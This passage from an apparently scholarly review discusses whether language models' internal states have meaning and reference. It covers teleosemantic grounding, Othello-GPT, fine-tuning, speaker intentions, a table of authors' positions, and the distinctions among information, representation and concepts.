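- communicative: the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other
- epistemic: a link to a database of facts

They argue that only referential grounding solves the dictionary problem. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog just connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the picture a picture of dogs.

Their account of referential grounding comes from a theory that philosophers developed for animals. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) illustrates the theory with a frog that catches flies. When a fly passes, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs whose cells responded reliably to flies ate better and left more offspring. The cells therefore meet two conditions. They carry information about flies, and they exist in their present form because carrying that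 information was useful. The second condition makes mistakes possible, because a cell that fires at a pellet has failed to do what evolution selected it to do.

Language models could meet the first condition because people write about the world, so the text carries information about it. They could meet the second through fine-tuning. When developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, the training preserves states that help it get the facts right.

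In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially where strict rules apply. One example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Yetman reports that 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. The figure was still 99.98 per cent after the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play. Interpretability research on such models indicates that they encode the position of the pieces and use it to choose moves. Training would favour such states because which moves are legal depends on the position.

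Cojocariu objects that the frog's cells succeed or fail by helping it catch flies, whereas a chatbot's states succeed or fail by pleasing human raters. If all the raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would reward the answer "Sydney". On this view, any connection to Australia lies in the raters' beliefs rather than in the chatbot's states.

Schoolchildren also learn capital cities from people who may be wrong, so depending on others can't by itself rule out reference. Cojocariu would answer that a child has dealt with many things directly before learning words for them. A child who learns "cat" already knows cats from seeing, hearing and touching them, and a text-only model has nothing comparable. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference. The objection is weaker against recent robot models,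 whose training rewards them for moving objects successfully.

Fine-tuning may also change a model too little to make its states refer to things. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks it mainly controls a model's output and leaves the model's representation of language almost unchanged. Søgaard imagines an extreme case in which a model is already so good that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. The files before and after fine-tuning would be identical, but if fine-tuning creates reference, only the second would have states that refer to things, which Søgaard considers absurd.

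But the ants' trail and Luke's message are identical too, and they differ in meaning because of their histories. Anyone who accepts that difference can also accept a difference between the two files, though no test of the files could detect it. If reference depends on history in this way, a researcher can't establish reference just by inspecting a model's clusters.

### Intentions and outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs have no meaning because the model doesn't intend anything by them. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her sentence false, so "bat" must have the meaning she intended, even though the other meaning would have made the sentence true. They extend this to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could belong to many possible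 languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one.

Such intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that models have nothing similar. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers supply the meaning themselves and can learn something true by doing so. A photocopy of a book has meaning because it preserves what the writer meant, but a model composes new sentences.

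One of their reasons for denying that models have such states is mistaken. They argue that a model can't distinguish the meanings of "bat" because it encodes the word in the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. The static embedding is the same in both cases, but contextual embeddings vary with the meaning, as BERT's vectors for "bank" showed. They would still say that a difference between two vectors isn't a difference in what the vectors are about.

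The argument is also mainly about what somebody says with a sentence on a particular occasion, and a person can have the concept of a bat without saying anything. The account of Sita's intention relies on her already having the concept, so we would have to know whether a model has anything like Sita's two concepts before we could use the argument to decide whether its outputs have meaning. The argument therefore can't settle whether regions of an embedding space are concepts.

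### Where the authors stand

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions and adds a sixth.

| Position on language models | Held by |
|---|---|
| They have syntax but no meaning | Bender and Koller |
| They have meaning from relations among words, but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill |
| They also have reference, because their structure matches that of the world | Søgaard's earlier work |
| They also have reference, through the history of their words | Mandelkern and Linzen |
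| Only chatbots trained on human feedback have reference | Coelho Mollo and Millière in 2023 |
| They have reference through both structure and history | Søgaard in 2025 |

Nissani belongs in the first row, and so do Hattiangadi and Schoubye, at least for outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary fits the fifth row less well, because they allow that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Søgaard suspects that people in the first two rows hardly disagree, since nobody can plausibly deny that models learn how words are related.

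Søgaard's evidence for the third position is that programs can match the embedding spaces of two languages without a dictionary, and can match text embeddings with image embeddings. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference because it connects one representation to another rather than to the world.

The mathematician Max Newman published an objection in 1928 that applies here. If we can choose the relations freely, any collection of things can match any structure of the right size. Four stones match the arrangement of "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" if we can assign whatever "distance" we need to each pair of stones. Søgaard replies that we can't choose a model's distances freely, because cosine fixes them. This answers the objection only for the model's side of the comparison. We also need relations in the world that nobody has invented to fit, such as similarities of hue among colours.

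Søgaard's sixth position is attractive because different words may get their reference in different ways. Colour words have a distinctive arrangement that could help identify what they stand for, but the name "Peano" has none, and only its history connects it to Peano.

### Information, representation and concepts

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a vector carries information about birds, whether it represents birds for the system that contains it, and whether that system has the concept BIRD.

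An embedding space can carry information about which words name birds without having any meaningful organisation. Yetman measures such information as mutual information. Suppose half the words on a list name birds, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given word does. If a rule applied to the vectors is right for 90 per cent of the words of each kind, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the rule has extracted 0.53 bits of information. But an arbitrary code number for each word would carry the full 1 bit, because anyone with the right list could look up which numbers belong to bird names.

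For a state to represent birds, the system has to use the information. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient:

- The state carries information about birds.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave in a consistent way towards birds, or in answering questions about them, even when circumstances change a little.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

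A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink used to print it, but only the information about the streets affects where a traveller goes. So for the traveller, the map represents the streets and not the ink. Interventions are the natural way to test whether a language model uses information in this way. The position of a weekday on its circle is a good candidate for a representation in this sense, because moving it changes the model's answer as predicted.

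These conditions leave open whether the model represents birds or only patterns in text about birds, and Yetman deliberately takes no position on that question. The arguments about history and selection are attempts to answer it. An intervention alone can't answer it, because the same change in the output would fit both descriptions.

Having the concept BIRD takes more than representing birds. If the selection account is right, the frog's cells represent flies, but the frog can't wonder whether flies sleep or work out that a dead fly was once alive. Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations amount to concepts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content doesn't entail understanding language. Nissani, by contrast, infers directly from the limits of what text can determine that models understand nothing.
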